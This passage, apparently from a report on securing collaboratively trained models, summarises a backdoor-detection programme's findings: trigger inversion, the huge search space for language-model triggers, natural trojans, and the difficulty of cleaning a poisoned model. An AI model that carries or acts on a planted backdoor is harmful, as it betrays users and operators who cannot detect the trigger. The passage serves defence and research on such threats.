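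The other approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that would activate the backdoor. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

Detectors that worked for images often failed for language and took considerable work to adapt. Language models posed the hardest problem. The 128,256-token vocabulary that Pluralis used allows about 3 × 10²⁵ five-token phrases. A search does not have to try them all, but a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that such attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models.

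Checks on finished models also produce false alarms. The programme found that ordinary training can create "natural trojans" when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a weakness even though nobody planted it, so finding a trigger does not prove that a training node was malicious.

An operator who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. The methods tested in TrojAI reduced the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a treated model was clean. An operator who discovers a malicious node late may have to restore weights saved before that node joined and retrain from there. This requires old checkpoints and a record of which nodes contributed to each round.

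TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations obtain them from others and cannot inspect the training. It did not test methods for finding poisoned examples in a dataset. Parties who train a model together can save data, code and intermediate weights as evidence during training, and the difficulties that TrojAI found with large models are a strong reason to do so. For models already in use, Reese and colleagues recommend combining safeguards, including careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters on its inputs and outputs, and continuous monitoring.
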